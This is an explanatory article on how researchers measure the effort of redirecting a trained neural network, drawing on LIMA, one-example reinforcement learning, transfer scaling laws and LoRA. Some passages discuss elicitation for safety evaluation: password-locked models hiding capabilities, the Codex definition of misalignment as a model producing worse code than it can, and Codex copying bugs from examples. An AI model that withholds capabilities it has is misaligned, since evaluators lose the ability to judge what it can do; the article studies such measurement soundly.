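# Units for measuring the effort of redirecting a neural network to a new task

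## What a unit of effort has to measure

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters or weights. Training sets those values so that the network does a task well, such as predicting the next word of a text or labelling photographs. People who later want the network to do something else usually train it a little longer on a few worked examples, attach a small set of extra parameters, or put an instruction in front of its input, rather than start over. Each of these methods redirects (or retargets) the trained network, meaning that it makes the network perform a chosen new task.

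Researchers have used several units to measure the effort of redirecting a neural network to a new task: examples, training steps, arithmetic operations, free parameters, words of prompt and, most recently, bits. The amount of effort matters in practice because it determines who can redirect the model. It may also be evidence of what the model could already do. If a language model starts solving chemistry problems after twenty examples, one might infer that it could do chemistry all along and that the examples only switched the ability on. People who judge whether a model is safe to release want to know when that inference holds.

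### Training a network and redirecting it

Training a large language model begins with a long phase called pre-training. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes this phase for models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. Meta's Llama Team split a huge body of text, much of it from the web, into tokens (words or pieces of words, from a vocabulary of 128,000) and trained the networks on about 15 trillion of them to predict the next token. After pre-training, a network has learned a great deal about language and the world, but it does not yet follow instructions.

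That comes in post-training. One of the main methods is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the network further on worked examples of the task. The network processes a batch of requests paired with good answers. The training algorithm then computes the gradient, the direction in which small changes to the weights would most reduce the error, and moves the weights a short way along it. Each move is a gradient step, and one pass through all the examples is an epoch.

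Reinforcement learning (RL) doesn't require example answers. The network makes its own attempts, a person or a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) suggested this for Codex, OpenAI's early code-writing model, with human reviewers and automated tests providing the scores.

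Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight, so each redirected copy of a network is as large as the original. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a much smaller alternative, low-rank adaptation. Most of a language model's weights sit in rectangular tables of numbers, or matrices. LoRA freezes such a matrix W, with d rows and k columns, and adds to it the product of two thin ones:

W′ = W + AB

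Here A has d rows and r columns, and B has r rows and k columns (Hu and colleagues swap the letters). The inner dimension r is the rank. Training changes only A and B, which together contain r(d + k) numbers, compared with d × k in W. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, a full update has about 16.8 million free numbers and a rank-1 update has 8,192. The rank-1 update is also more restricted, because every column of the change must be a multiple of a single column. One of the two matrices starts at zero, so training starts from the unaltered network.

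Another way to redirect a network is to put a prompt before the input and leave the weights unchanged. A text prompt is ordinary writing, such as an instruction or a few solved problems. The model turns each token into a vector, which is a list of 4,096 numbers in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. A soft prompt supplies such vectors directly. Gradient steps tune these vectors while the network stays frozen, and the tuned vectors need not correspond to any word in the vocabulary.

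### Target performance and the effort curve

An effort figure is meaningful only relative to a target performance, which depends on both the scoring rule and the threshold for success. Chen and colleagues tested Codex on 164 hand-written programming problems, each with automatic tests. Codex solved 28.8% of them with one attempt per problem, and 70.2% when it had a hundred attempts per problem and needed only one to succeed. If the target is 50%, Codex needs redirecting under the first rule but not under the second.

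An effort curve plots the score on the new task against the effort spent, in whatever unit. In *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020) used a similar curve to compare representations, the encodings of data on which a small new predictor can learn a task. They plotted the predictor's error against the number of examples. Such curves can be compared by the error at a fixed number of examples, or by the number of examples needed to reach a fixed error. They argued for fixing the error, and built a case in which fixing the number of examples misleads.

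In that case the inputs are strings of d bits, and the label records whether the number of ones at certain secret positions is odd or even. One representation is the correct label, flipped, say, one time in ten. A learner that uses it is right 90% of the time from the start and never improves. The other representation is the raw string. A learner that uses it does little better than guess until it has seen about d suitably different examples, when it can solve for the secret positions by algebra and make no more errors. The noisy label is therefore the better representation when examples are few, but the raw string is better when there are many.

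Fixing the target removes the dependence on how many examples the experimenter happened to have, but the result still depends on which target is chosen. If the target is 85%, the noisy label needs no examples. If it is 95%, the noisy label never reaches it, and the raw string needs about d examples. The effort curves of two networks can cross in the same way, so a claim that one takes less effort than the other may hold only at the stated target. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) faced this problem when they measured effort in bits in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*. They saw no principled way to choose one pair of budget and score, so they studied the trade-off between the two.

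Some experimenters set the target relative to each network. The usual quantity is the gap recovered:

gap recovered = (score reached − starting score) / (score of full fine-tuning − starting score)

*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, for instance, reports in its abstract that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to 50% of the gap between the model's starting score and its score after full fine-tuning, and that training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. This ratio puts tasks and models with very different scores on a single scale, but it doesn't show the scores themselves. A model that improves from 20% to 40% correct has recovered half its gap if full fine-tuning reaches 60%, and so has a model that improves from 70% to 75% if full fine-tuning reaches 80%. The ratio also depends on the result of one particular full fine-tuning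 run, and it is mostly noise when the gap is small.

The gap can also vanish. The Llama Team tried adding the training sets of two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MATH, at the end of pre-training. The 8-billion-parameter model's validation scores rose by 24.0% and 6.4% respectively. The 405-billion-parameter model's improvement was negligible, which the team attributed to its existing reasoning ability. Both models got the same number of examples, but it makes little sense to ask how many examples a model needs to learn a task it can already do.

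### Why a measured effort is an upper bound

Every effort figure comes from a search that found a working intervention, so it gives only an upper bound on the minimum effort required. If a thousand examples reach the target, nine hundred might also reach it, or ten very well-chosen ones. Nobody can check all the alternatives, because there are more than 10^2,000 ways to pick a thousand examples from a stock of a hundred thousand. For program length, the unit that Vergara-Browne and colleagues use, the minimum cannot be computed even in principle, because no general procedure can find the length of the shortest program that reaches a given target.

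Methods that take less effort do turn up. In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) trained small image generators on large red circles, large blue circles and small red circles, then tested them on small blue circles, which the training had left out. For much of training, the models failed to produce small blue circles when prompted in the ordinary way, but the researchers could get them by intervening on the network's internal representations. An experimenter with access only to the ordinary input would have recorded that no prompt suffices and that the model needed more training. These are toy models, with two or three visual attributes and images 32 pixels wide, and Park and colleagues offer the extension to large models as a hypothesis, but one clear case is enough to show that the effort measured with one method is only an upper bound on the effort needed.

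There are similar, though less exact, cases among larger models. Park and colleagues recall that language models did badly on several BIG-Bench tasks until researchers prompted them to reason in steps, which brought large gains. Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025), in *The Elicitation Game*, note that people have sometimes brought out latent capabilities long after a model's release. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* starts from the observation that simple prompting often fails to bring out a model's full capabilities.

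A low figure is therefore more informative about the model than a high one. A result that fifty examples were enough shows that the model needs no more than fifty, but a result that fifty thousand were needed partly reflects the experimenter's choices, which may have included poor examples or a bad learning rate. Comparisons between models are harder still, because both figures depend on such choices. If a team tunes its training settings on a small model and reuses them on a large one, the two figures overstate the effort required by different amounts, and their order may reflect the tuning more than the networks.

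A bound in one unit also gives no information about effort in the others. Vergara-Browne and colleagues count the length of the finished program and leave out the procedure that produced it. This is a legitimate choice, but it means a ten-word prompt counts as short even if finding it took a month of computer time.

### Elicitation, teaching and the Codex definition

Elicitation brings out a capability the network already had, while teaching gives it one it lacked. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, illustrate how little elicitation may need. Asked "What is 2 + 2?", a model could reasonably reply "4", "a simple addition problem" or "2 × 2". One example of the wanted kind of answer can show the model which to give, without teaching it addition.

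Donoway and colleagues point out that a model with a latent capability and a model without it may get the same score before any training, and both may then improve with it. The difference matters for risk because an actor with few resources may be able to surface a latent capability with little data and compute, but would have to supply a missing one. The lay summary of *Bits That Count* makes the same distinction between a model that has dangerous knowledge but has not been given the right prompt and a model that lacks the knowledge.

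The effort of redirecting a model may separate cases that its starting score cannot. An appendix to the Codex paper contains an early and explicit version of this idea. Chen and colleagues wanted a measurable test for misalignment. Roughly, they called a model misaligned if it produces B where the user would prefer A, although it is capable of A and capable of telling which of the two the user wants. This required a definition of "capable", for which they gave only sufficient conditions. A model is capable of a task if it can be made to perform it by prompt engineering, by "fine-tuning on a much smaller quantity of data than used ...", by model surgery, or by some other technique that "harnesses capabilities latent in the model rather than adding new capabilities". It is also capable of a task if it is capable of another task that requires it.

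Chen and colleagues then applied the definition to Codex. They gave it programming problems preceded by three solved ones, whose solutions were either correct or subtly buggy. Codex wrote worse code after the buggy examples, the gap grew with model size, and an explicit instruction to write correct code helped only a little. Since the same model did better after correct examples, they concluded that it was capable of better code than it was producing. The definition also required that the model be able to tell when the user wanted correct code. They assumed that it could easily be fine-tuned to detect the instruction, and took this as evidence of an existing capability without doing the fine-tuning.

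The definition gives only sufficient conditions, which its later users can easily forget. Failing to meet them doesn't show that a model lacks the capability. Even if every low-effort intervention tried so far has failed, an untried one might work, because the least effort found so far is only an upper bound on the effort needed.

The weak spot in the definition is its fine-tuning clause, which can be read in two ways. On the first reading, the closing phrase about latent capabilities applies to the whole list, so fine-tuning on little data counts only when it harnesses something latent. The definition is then safe but circular, since one would need to know whether the capability was latent before applying it. On the second reading, fine-tuning on little data counts by itself. The definition then makes the substantive claim that such a small dataset could not have supplied the capability,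 and people rely on this claim when they infer from low effort that the capability was already present.

One reason to believe this is that a small dataset cannot contain a large body of facts. But some skills are compact enough that a handful of examples could teach them to a model that had never encountered them. An example is an arbitrary rule such as "reply with the third word of the question, spelled backwards". The model would already be able to count words and reverse letters, and would learn to combine the two. Whether to call the combination latent depends partly on how finely one divides capabilities, and the definition gives no guidance on that.

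"Much smaller" has no number attached either, and the amount of pre-training it is compared with changes over time. Chen and colleagues made Codex by fine-tuning GPT language models on 100 billion tokens of code. A 12-billion-parameter GPT model had solved none of the 164 problems, while Codex at the same size solved 28.8%. They were surprised to find that starting from a pre-trained network made training faster but did not improve the final result, possibly because there was so much code to train on. This looks very much like teaching. Yet 100 billion tokens is less than 1% of the amount used to pre-train Llama 3, so a criterion relative to pre-training, read literally, would let a run of Codex's size count as elicitation today.

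### One job counted in every unit

An ordinary small fine-tuning job shows how the units change as the network grows. The example uses two models with the published shapes of the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, both assumed to have been pre-trained on 15 trillion tokens. Each model is fine-tuned on 1,000 examples of 500 tokens each, for 3 epochs, in batches of 16. The table also includes two prompts that could be used instead of fine-tuning.

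| Unit | 8 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Gradient steps | about 188 | about 188 |
| Compute | 7.2 × 10^16 FLOP | 6.3 × 10^17 FLOP |
| Compute as a share of pre-training | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10 million |
| Parameters in a rank-1 LoRA | 2.6 million | 12.9 million |
| The same as a share of all parameters | 0.033% | 0.018% |
| Text prompt of 200 tokens | at most 3,400 bits | at most 3,400 bits |
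| Soft prompt of 20 vectors, 16 bits per number | 1.3 million bits | 2.6 million bits |

The number of steps is 3,000 example presentations divided by 16. Training for nine epochs instead of three would triple the number of steps but leave the number of examples at 1,000.

Compute is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. A common rule is that training takes 6 operations per parameter per token, about two for the prediction and four for the gradient. The rule fits the Llama Team's figures for their largest model: 6 × 405 billion parameters × 15.6 trillion tokens is 3.8 × 10^25, the total they report. The table's values come from applying the rule to the 1.5 million tokens processed in the fine-tuning job. The rule somewhat overstates the compute for LoRA because the frozen weights need no gradients of their own; Hu and colleagues measured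 a 25% speed-up on the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

The larger model takes 8.75 times as much compute in absolute terms, but the same share of its pre-training compute, because the parameter count is a factor in both amounts and cancels. The share is therefore a ratio of two amounts of text, 1.5 million tokens to 15 trillion, and would be the same for a model of any size with that much pre-training. It is also tiny for practically any fine-tuning job, so "a ten-millionth of pre-training compute" is less informative than it sounds.

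In each layer of the smaller model, the adapter covers seven matrices, four that handle attention between tokens and three in the feed-forward part. At rank 1, their values of d + k sum to 81,920 per layer, and there are 32 layers. The larger model has wider matrices, with a sum of 161,792 per layer, and 80 layers. At the same rank, its adapter therefore has nearly five times as many trained parameters, but they make up a little over half as large a share of the network. The parameter count and the percentage are both correct, but they give opposite answers about which model got the bigger adapter.

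Specifying a token from a vocabulary of 128,000 takes about 17 bits, so a 200-token text prompt takes about 3,400. This is an upper bound, since real prose is predictable and compresses well, and it is equal for the two models only because they share a vocabulary. Each soft-prompt vector has as many numbers as the network is wide, so twenty of them take twice as many bits in the larger model as in the smaller one. Even in the smaller model, they take nearly 400 times as many bits as the text prompt, though they fill a tenth as many positions. Their storage size is also an upper bound, since perhaps most of those bits are unnecessary.

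The table lists what goes into redirecting each model, but it doesn't show whether either would reach a given target. The same thousand examples might bring one network past the target and leave the other short of it. Each unit therefore raises two questions. The first is whether a figure keeps its meaning when the network is nine times larger, or shifts with width, depth or vocabulary for reasons unrelated to the task. The second is what a low figure shows about the network as it was before anyone intervened.

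## Number of examples: from a thousand demonstrations to one

Examples are a natural unit of effort because somebody has to write, collect or check each one. They are also the unit used in the best-known argument that fine-tuning adds little to what a language model can already do.

### A thousand demonstrations

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on 1,000 requests paired with good answers. LLaMA is a base model, meaning it had no training beyond pre-training. They took 750 of the pairs from web forums and how-to articles, wrote 200 themselves, and adapted the other 50 from an existing collection of language tasks. They deliberately varied the requests but kept all the answers in the style of a helpful assistant. The pairs totaled about 750,000 tokens, and they trained the model for up to 15 passes over them, with no reinforcement learning.

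Zhou and colleagues tested LIMA on 300 new requests, showing crowd workers its answers next to a competitor's. The workers judged LIMA's answer equal or better in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, 58% with Google's Bard and 65% with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained on human feedback. The competitors' answers date from April 2023. The workers also tended to prefer LIMA to the same LLaMA network fine-tuned on the Alpaca dataset's 52,000 examples. When the researchers graded 50 of LIMA's answers individually, 88% met the request and half were excellent.

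Far fewer than a thousand examples could have a visible effect. LIMA's thousand training examples included no multi-turn conversations, and 45.2% of its replies in ten test conversations were excellent. After the researchers added 30 dialogues to the training set, 76.1% were excellent.

The experiment tested what Zhou and colleagues named the superficial alignment hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, a model learns its knowledge and capabilities almost entirely during pre-training, and alignment, the later training that turns it into an assistant, teaches it which formats to use with people. If so, a small set of examples should be enough to make a good assistant, and a thousand were. The result fits the hypothesis, but it doesn't rule out that fine-tuning taught the model more than formats.

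The number of examples also leaves out the work of choosing which version of the model to keep. During training, the model got worse at predicting held-out text, the usual automatic measure, while its answers got better. Zhou and colleagues therefore picked the final version by hand, from between the fifth and tenth passes through the training data, using 50 further requests.

### Accuracy keeps rising

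Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, turned from human preference to benchmarks that score each answer objectively. They fine-tuned base models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, on 100, 500, 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000 examples, or as many as the task had. Every run adjusted all the weights and made three passes over the data. They found that the score P, in percent, rises with the number of examples D roughly as a power law:

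P = a × D^(1/b)

Here a is the score the curve gives at one example, and a larger b means the score rises more slowly. Using ten times as many examples multiplies the score by 10^(1/b). For the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, the fits were as follows.

| Task | Examples available | a | b | Relative gain from ten times the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 7,500 | 19.47 | 7.66 | 35% |
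| Questions that combine two facts (SubQA) | 2,700 | 11.54 | 7.77 | 34% |
| Programming (HumanEval+) | 10,000 | 27.14 | 23.43 | 10% |
| Following instructions (IFEval), trained on Conifer data | 5,000 | 31.06 | 11.90 | 21% |
| Following instructions (IFEval), trained on Dolly data | 15,000 | 30.94 | 21.12 | 12% |

On mathematics, the curve gives 36% after 100 examples, 48% after 1,000 (the measured score was 46.5%) and 62% after all 7,500. The fit cannot hold far outside the range tested, because it gives a score of zero with no examples and reaches 100% at about 280,000. Each curve has two free parameters and was fitted to only about six dataset sizes, so other slowly rising curves might fit equally well.

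Raghavendra and colleagues then fine-tuned the same Llama 3 on LIMA's thousand examples. This copy solved 14.7% of the GSM8K problems, while the copy trained on a thousand mathematics problems solved 46.5%. But when GPT-4o compared the two copies' answers to those problems, using the judging instructions from the LIMA study, it preferred the LIMA-trained copy 84.4% of the time and the mathematics-trained copy 0.24% of the time. On the two-fact questions, the copy trained on the task was more accurate, and GPT-4o also preferred its answers.

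The two studies measured different effort curves, so both can be right. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on up to 16 times as much forum data, and its helpfulness, which ChatGPT graded from 1 to 6, stayed flat. If the goal is an answer that people like, adding examples beyond a thousand good ones may not help. If the goal is accuracy on GSM8K, the fitted curve for Llama 3 implies that a model needs about 250 examples to reach 40% and about 2,800 to reach 55%. Vergara-Browne and colleagues attribute much of the dispute to undefined terms in the hypothesis, so they restate it in bits.

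### Format, reasoning and new facts

Rising accuracy doesn't by itself refute the hypothesis, because the extra examples might only help the model use an existing skill more reliably. To test this, Raghavendra and colleagues had GPT-4o label the errors in wrong answers. Formatting errors levelled off after about 100 examples, as the hypothesis predicts, but reasoning and arithmetic errors kept falling. They also report that, across the stages of training, the total number of mistakes correlated more closely with reasoning errors than with formatting errors (r² of 0.98 against 0.93 in mathematics).

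That correlation is weak evidence, because the comparison had only four stages (no fine-tuning, 100 examples, 1,000 and the full set) and a wrong answer in the right format almost has to contain a mistake in reasoning or arithmetic. Fewer reasoning errors also don't show that a skill is new. Raghavendra and colleagues acknowledge this when they write that models may improve their reasoning "or learn to apply it effectively". They also tested every model without solved problems in the prompt, so the base model's starting score may understate what it could do.

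Their experiment with news is better evidence of teaching. They collected 100 events from after March 2023, when Llama 3 8B's pre-training data ended, and fine-tuned the model on one question and answer about each. Its score on those questions rose from 8% to 65%. On questions that combined the event with another fact, such as the name of a singer's father, it rose from 12% to 37%. A copy first fine-tuned on multi-step questions rose from 32% to 81% on the direct questions and from 27% to 55% on the combined ones. The model needed only memory to answer the direct questions, since it had trained on them, but it had known nothing about most of the events before.

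A hundred examples can therefore teach, provided that what is missing is small enough to fit into them. (Researchers can test more directly whether a low count reveals an existing capability by using password-locked models, because they know that the hidden capability is there.)

### One problem, two million attempts

In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) cut the training set to a single mathematics problem. They used reinforcement learning with an automatic check that scores an attempt 1 if its final answer matches the answer key and 0 otherwise. Their main model was Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a 1.5-billion-parameter base model already specialised in mathematics. Training on one problem raised its score on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, from 36.0% to 73.6%, and its average over six mathematics benchmarks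 from 17.6% to 35.7%. Training on 1,209 problems, including that one, gave 73.6% and 35.9%.

Reducing the number of examples to one did not reduce the other measures of effort. The best average came at step 2,000. The model made 1,024 attempts at the same problem at each step (128 copies with eight attempts each), so it had made about two million attempts by then. Wang and colleagues count eight gradient updates per step, for a total of 16,000. Training on LIMA's thousand examples in batches of 32 took fewer than 500 updates. Even if an attempt averaged only 100 tokens, the attempts would total 200 million tokens, against at most 11 million for LIMA, though the model trained on one example is smaller and needs less computation per token.

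Finding the problem also took effort. Wang and colleagues first trained the model on all 1,209 problems for 500 steps, then ranked the problems by how much the model's success rate on each had varied. But the choice mattered less than this procedure suggests. They trained the model separately on each of 14 problems from the top, middle and bottom of the ranking, and 12 of them raised the MATH500 score by 28 to 38 points. A problem with a wrong answer in the key raised it by 18 points, and one that was too hard for the model raised it by 9. The scores for all runs, including the run on 1,209 problems, are inflated because they come from the version of the model that did best on the test benchmarks.

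The top-ranked problem is about the pressure of wind on a sail. The base model could already do every step with high probability except the last, which was to calculate the cube root of 2,048. Training on this problem raised scores in every branch of mathematics on MATH500, though it is hard to see how it could teach geometry or number theory. Wang and colleagues conclude that the reasoning ability was already "buried in the base model".

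Their control experiments support this, and also suggest that much of the improvement was rather shallow. In one control, they removed the reward and trained the model only to make its output more varied. After 20 steps, its MATH500 score had risen from 36.0% to 63.4%. In another, they trained it with a wrong answer that it could never guess, and the score reached 64.4%. So about 27 of the 38 points did not depend on the answer. Before training, the model sometimes repeated a stray word and never gave a final answer, so its initial score was a poor measure of what it could do. Wang and colleagues attribute a large part of the gain to fixing such formatting faults, both in the run on 1,209 problems and in the runs on one. They add that some problems, including the wind problem, brought an obvious further gain.

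Another part of the gain came from continuing to train after the model could solve its training problem. The model trained on the problem that gave the best average solved it almost every time before step 100, but its benchmark average rose by a further 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000. Late in training, its reasoning on that problem turned into multilingual gibberish mixed with correct steps, but its answers to test problems stayed readable.

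Practice of this kind can in principle teach a model something new, so needing only one example is little evidence of elicitation. AlphaZero mastered Go without any human games by playing 140 million games of its own (Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues, *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, 2021), yet a count of examples would put the effort at zero. In Wang and colleagues' case, the evidence for elicitation is that the base model had nearly solved the problem already, that 20 steps without any reward brought most of the gain, and that the gain spread to unrelated topics.

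How much one problem helps also depends on the model. The table gives averages over the six benchmarks when the wind problem is the only example.

| Model | Before | One problem | 1,209 problems | Share of the larger set's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 17.6% | 35.0% | 35.9% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 22.4% | 40.2% | 42.8% | 87% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2.0% | 15.0% | 22.0% | 65% |
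| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 17.5% | 19.0% | 19.8% | 65% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 37.4% | 44.3% | 49.1% | 59% |

Training on one problem produced nearly all of the gain from training on 1,209 for the two base models already specialised in mathematics. It produced about two thirds of the gain for the general Qwen model of the same size as the smaller one. The Llama figure means little because the whole gain was 2.3 points.

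### Why examples differ in worth

Examples differ in length. The how-to articles made up a fifth of LIMA's examples but nearly half of its tokens, because their answers averaged 1,811 tokens. Answers in the 50 pairs from the collection of language tasks averaged 92 tokens.

Quality can matter more than length. In Raghavendra and colleagues' instruction-following tests, the Conifer data contained requests with many explicit constraints, much like the benchmark, while the Dolly data contained plain questions such as how to start running. The fitted curves for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 predict that reaching 48% takes about 180 Conifer examples or about 10,700 Dolly examples. The ratio of 60 is rough because small changes in b alter it greatly, but the model, benchmark and target are the same for both datasets. Zhou and colleagues compared training on 2,000 filtered forum answers with training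 on 2,000 unfiltered ones, and the model trained on the filtered answers scored half a point higher on the six-point scale.

An example is also worth more if it rules out behaviours that the other examples allow. Suppose a task description fits a thousand behaviours equally well. If each new example rules out half of those remaining, ten examples are enough to single out one behaviour. If the examples all resemble the first, a hundred may do no better than one. This may be why training on 2,000 articles that all answered "how to" questions produced a worse assistant than training on 2,000 answers from varied forums, although Zhou and colleagues note that the two sources differ in other ways too.

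In reinforcement learning, the worth of an example depends on the network as well. The method that Wang and colleagues mainly used handles attempts in groups of eight and gives each attempt a weight:

weight = (score − group average) / standard deviation of the group's scores

If one attempt in eight is right, it gets a weight of about 2.6 and each wrong attempt gets about −0.4, so training pushes the model towards the right one. If all eight are right, or all eight are wrong, every score equals the average and the reward has no effect. A problem that is useful for training one model can therefore be useless for a stronger model that always solves it or a weaker one that never does. The answer key for the wind problem had 12.8, a slightly wrong value that the base model gave in 6.3% of its attempts. At that rate, about four in ten groups of eight would contain at least one rewarded attempt,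 which is enough for learning to start.

### How the count changes with model size

Larger models generally need fewer examples. Raghavendra and colleagues made separate fits to compare model sizes. By these fits, Llama 3 needs about 6,000 examples to reach 60% on GSM8K at 8 billion parameters, and about 290 at 70 billion. The factor of 20 is approximate, because the larger model had fewer training runs and larger batches, and batch size strongly affected results on small datasets.

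Hernandez and colleagues looked for a general law, measuring data in characters because examples vary in length. They trained networks of many sizes on Python code, some from scratch and some after pre-training on ordinary text, and compared their loss, the error in predicting the next token. If a pre-trained network reaches a certain loss after fine-tuning on D_F characters of Python, a network of the same size trained from scratch would need more Python to reach the same loss. The additional amount, called the effective data transferred (D_T), measures the benefit of pre-training in characters of Python.

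For each amount of fine-tuning data, they plotted the share of the total that came from pre-training against the number of parameters, N. The points followed this curve:

D_T / (D_F + D_T) = 1 / (1 + (N*/N)^0.38)

N* is the size at which pre-training supplies half of the total. Rearranging gives D_T/D_F = (N/N*)^0.38. N* itself grew as a power of D_F, and substituting that power produces the law:

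D_T = k × D_F^α × N^β

For transfer from text to Python, the fitted values are k = 19,000, α = 0.18 and β = 0.38. For a network with 40 million parameters and 300,000 characters of Python, D_F^α is about 9.7 and N^β is about 774, so D_T is 19,000 × 9.7 × 774, or roughly 142 million characters. Pre-training has in effect multiplied the fine-tuning data by about 470. Hernandez and colleagues got a multiplier of about 1,000 for the same case from their measured curves, so the formula seems accurate only to within a factor of about two here.

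The exponents imply that doubling the fine-tuning data raises D_T by only 13%, so the multiplier shrinks as examples accumulate. Making the network ten times larger multiplies D_T by 2.4. Getting the same increase by adding fine-tuning data would take 10^(0.38/0.18), or about 130, times as much data, which Hernandez and colleagues round to 100. Comparing D_T across network sizes is fair only while data is the bottleneck, because D_T is relative to a from-scratch network of the same size. Equal values for two sizes mean roughly equal loss only if extra parameters would not help the from-scratch networks, which was largely true in the fitted range.

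Pre-training helps more when its data is closer to the target. When half of the pre-training text was code in other programming languages, k rose to 210,000 and α fell to 0.096, while β stayed at 0.38. For the same small network with the same 300,000 characters, pre-training is then equivalent to about 550 million characters of target data.

The law can also be used to estimate how much of a new task a network had learned before fine-tuning. Hernandez and colleagues extrapolated it to a network of GPT-3's size fine-tuned on a single character of Python, which is close to no fine-tuning, and estimated that pre-training was worth the equivalent of 370 million characters of Python. They call the analysis relatively speculative because it reaches five orders of magnitude below their smallest dataset. To check whether stray Python in the pre-training text explained the transfer, they added 0.3%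 Python, about as much as would have accounted for it. A doubling of the effective data would have confirmed that explanation, but the effective data increased 4.5-fold.

The advantage of pre-training disappears when data is plentiful. The smallest pre-trained networks ended up worse than networks trained from scratch, an effect Hernandez and colleagues call ossification. Codex may be a milder case, since starting from a pre-trained network did not improve its final score. The law covers only one target, predicting Python, and only cases where the data is at most a tenth of what the network could use. Its exponents may not carry over to demonstrations of a task or to reinforcement learning.

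Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *When Scaling Meets LLM Finetuning*, came closer to ordinary fine-tuning. They worked on translation and summarisation with models of 1 to 16 billion parameters, and fitted the loss directly:

L = A / (X^α × D^β) + E

D is the number of examples, X is the model size or another factor such as the amount of pre-training data, and E is the loss that remains however much of either one adds. The exponents are not those of the previous law. Solving for D gives the number of examples needed for a chosen loss:

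D = (A / ((L − E) × X^α))^(1/β)

The number of examples needed falls as X^(−α/β), where X is model size and α and β are the scaling exponents for model size and number of examples. When Zhang and colleagues trained only a LoRA or a soft prompt, α was clearly larger than β, so doubling the model's size more than halves the examples needed. Full fine-tuning had a higher β, so it benefited more from additional data. In some cases, soft prompts did better with a few thousand examples and LoRA did better with more.

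The fit missed some results for the 16-billion-parameter models, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to fitting few model sizes and to unstable pre-training. Their smallest datasets had 8,000 examples, so it is uncertain whether the law holds in LIMA's range. They note that small datasets can give decent results and that more data still helps, especially when the task is well defined.

In some experiments, increasing model size usually helped more than adding pre-training data. *Scaling Laws for Data-Efficient Visual Transfer Learning* (2025) reports the opposite for image models, where more pre-training data typically helped more than a larger model or more fine-tuning examples. The number of examples that a given amount of pre-training can replace seems to vary by field.

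More pre-training may not replace examples altogether. *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) fits a law for a single network, the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia, with a term for this limit. With p the amount of pre-training, f the amount of fine-tuning data and G what the study calls the transfer gap, the law has the form

L = (A × p^(−α) + G) × f^(−β) + E

As pre-training grows, the first term in the brackets approaches zero, leaving only G. If G is close to zero, fine-tuning adds almost nothing after enough general pre-training. If G is large, examples of the task are still necessary no matter how long the pre-training was.

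## Gradient steps and compute: relearning what was left out of pre-training

A count of examples can miss most of the training. In the one-problem experiment, training took 16,000 gradient updates but used only one example. Counting the updates, or the arithmetic operations they require, avoids this problem, but these counts depend on other choices the experimenter makes.

### What a count of steps leaves out

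A gradient step changes the weights θ as follows:

θ_new = θ_old − η × g

Here g is the gradient of the error, averaged over the batch, and η is the learning rate, a number the experimenter picks to set how far the weights move. Most language models train with a variant that rescales g, but η has the same role. A single step can therefore use any amount of text and move the weights any distance.

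The amount of text in a step is the number of sequences in the batch times the length of each. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models on 305 million tokens, in batches of 16 sequences of 2,048 tokens each. That comes to about 9,300 steps, which they report as 10,000. Other batch sizes would give very different numbers of steps for the same data.

| Sequences per batch | Tokens per step | Steps for 305 million tokens |
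|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,048 | 149,000 |
| 16 | 32,768 | 9,300 |
| 128 | 262,144 | 1,160 |
| 2,048 | 4,194,304 | 73 |

The last row shows the batch size that O'Brien and colleagues used to pre-train the same models. Pre-training took about 131,000 steps, so 10,000 steps of fine-tuning is nearly 8% of pre-training when measured in steps, but 0.055% when measured in tokens.

Published step counts also differ in how many examples each step covers. In O'Brien and colleagues' list of earlier fine-tuning tests, Łucki and colleagues trained for up to 3,000 steps with one example per step. Tamirisa and colleagues stopped at 500 steps but used batches of up to 128, so they may have processed about 20 times as many examples.

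The learning rate also affects the count. In *Tina*, Wang, Asilis and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train LoRA adapters for a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The best version came 29% of the way through the data at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶, and 58% of the way through at 10⁻⁶, where its average score was only 0.6 points higher. In another test, a small change to the reinforcement learning algorithm moved the best version from 57% to 17% of the way through, with almost the same score.

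Full fine-tuning and LoRA also need different settings. Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, a guide based on experiments by John Schulman and Thinking Machines Lab, recommends a higher learning rate for LoRA and batches of fewer than 32 examples, because LoRA sometimes performs worse with large batches. With larger batches, full fine-tuning may process the same data in fewer steps, even though LoRA needs only about two thirds of the compute.

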